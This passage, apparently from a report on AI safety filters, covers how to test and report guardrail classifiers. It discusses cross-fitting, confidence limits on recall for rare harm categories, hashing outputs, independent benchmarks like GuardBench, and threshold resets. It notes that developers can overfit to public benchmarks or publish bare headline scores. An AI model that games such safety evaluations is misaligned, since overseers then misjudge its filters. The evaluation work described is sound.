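The first five items in the standard require no extra examples, only records of what the team did with the ones it had. This matters because harmful examples are expensive, and setting any aside for testing can seem wasteful. Experts have to write or find them, and some categories are dangerous to collect at all. Cross-fitting also makes better use of the labels. BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as the simple splits did with the same data. Neither keeping records nor cross-fitting helps much with a rare category. A filter that catches all 15 examples of some kind of harm could still miss up to 18% of new ones, at 95% confidence. No method of analysis will narrow that interval, so the report can only give it as it is.

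Outsiders can't check a score on a secret test set. But a developer can publish the filter's output on each numbered item and a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered it. Others can then confirm the arithmetic and check that the file stayed the same. The hash doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test or whether the labels are right. Sunaryono hashed his plans before each run, but without an outside registry, readers have to trust his record of when he did so.

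It is better to have an outsider run the test. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes GuardBench, a leaderboard run by independent researchers, as the first public validation of IBM's Granite Guardian models. The top four scored 85% or 86% across 40 datasets, including some on which IBM hadn't tested them. But developers can train their next guardrail on a public benchmark. An organisation that keeps the prompts private, limits each developer's runs and publishes the number of runs would avoid most of this problem, but it would need funding, and readers would have to trust it instead of the developer.

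A threshold is frozen only for one version of the filter, so a team can issue a new version with a new threshold when changing traffic makes the old one outdated. A team that resets its threshold every week can't run a full test each time, but it could freeze the rule for setting the threshold and publish the false positive rate that followed each reset over the past few months. This works well for false positives because harmless traffic is plentiful. Recall is harder because measuring it after each reset takes fresh harmful prompts. Published recall will therefore often describe a slightly older filter tested on slightly older attacks, and the report should at least give the date of that test.

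A full log of tries may be too much work for a small team. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026), a review of medical reporting rules, lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. A small team can do much less. Training software can record checkpoints and scores automatically, and a generous upper estimate of the number of candidates is enough for the Bonferroni limit.

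Automatic logs miss informal tries, such as an engineer reading the prompts the classifier missed and then rewording the policy. Disclosure can also make a careful team look worse, since it reports 500 candidates and a wide interval while a competitor publishes only "94%". Rating the competitor's procedure as "not established" removes some of the competitor's advantage, but only if customers read beyond the headline score.
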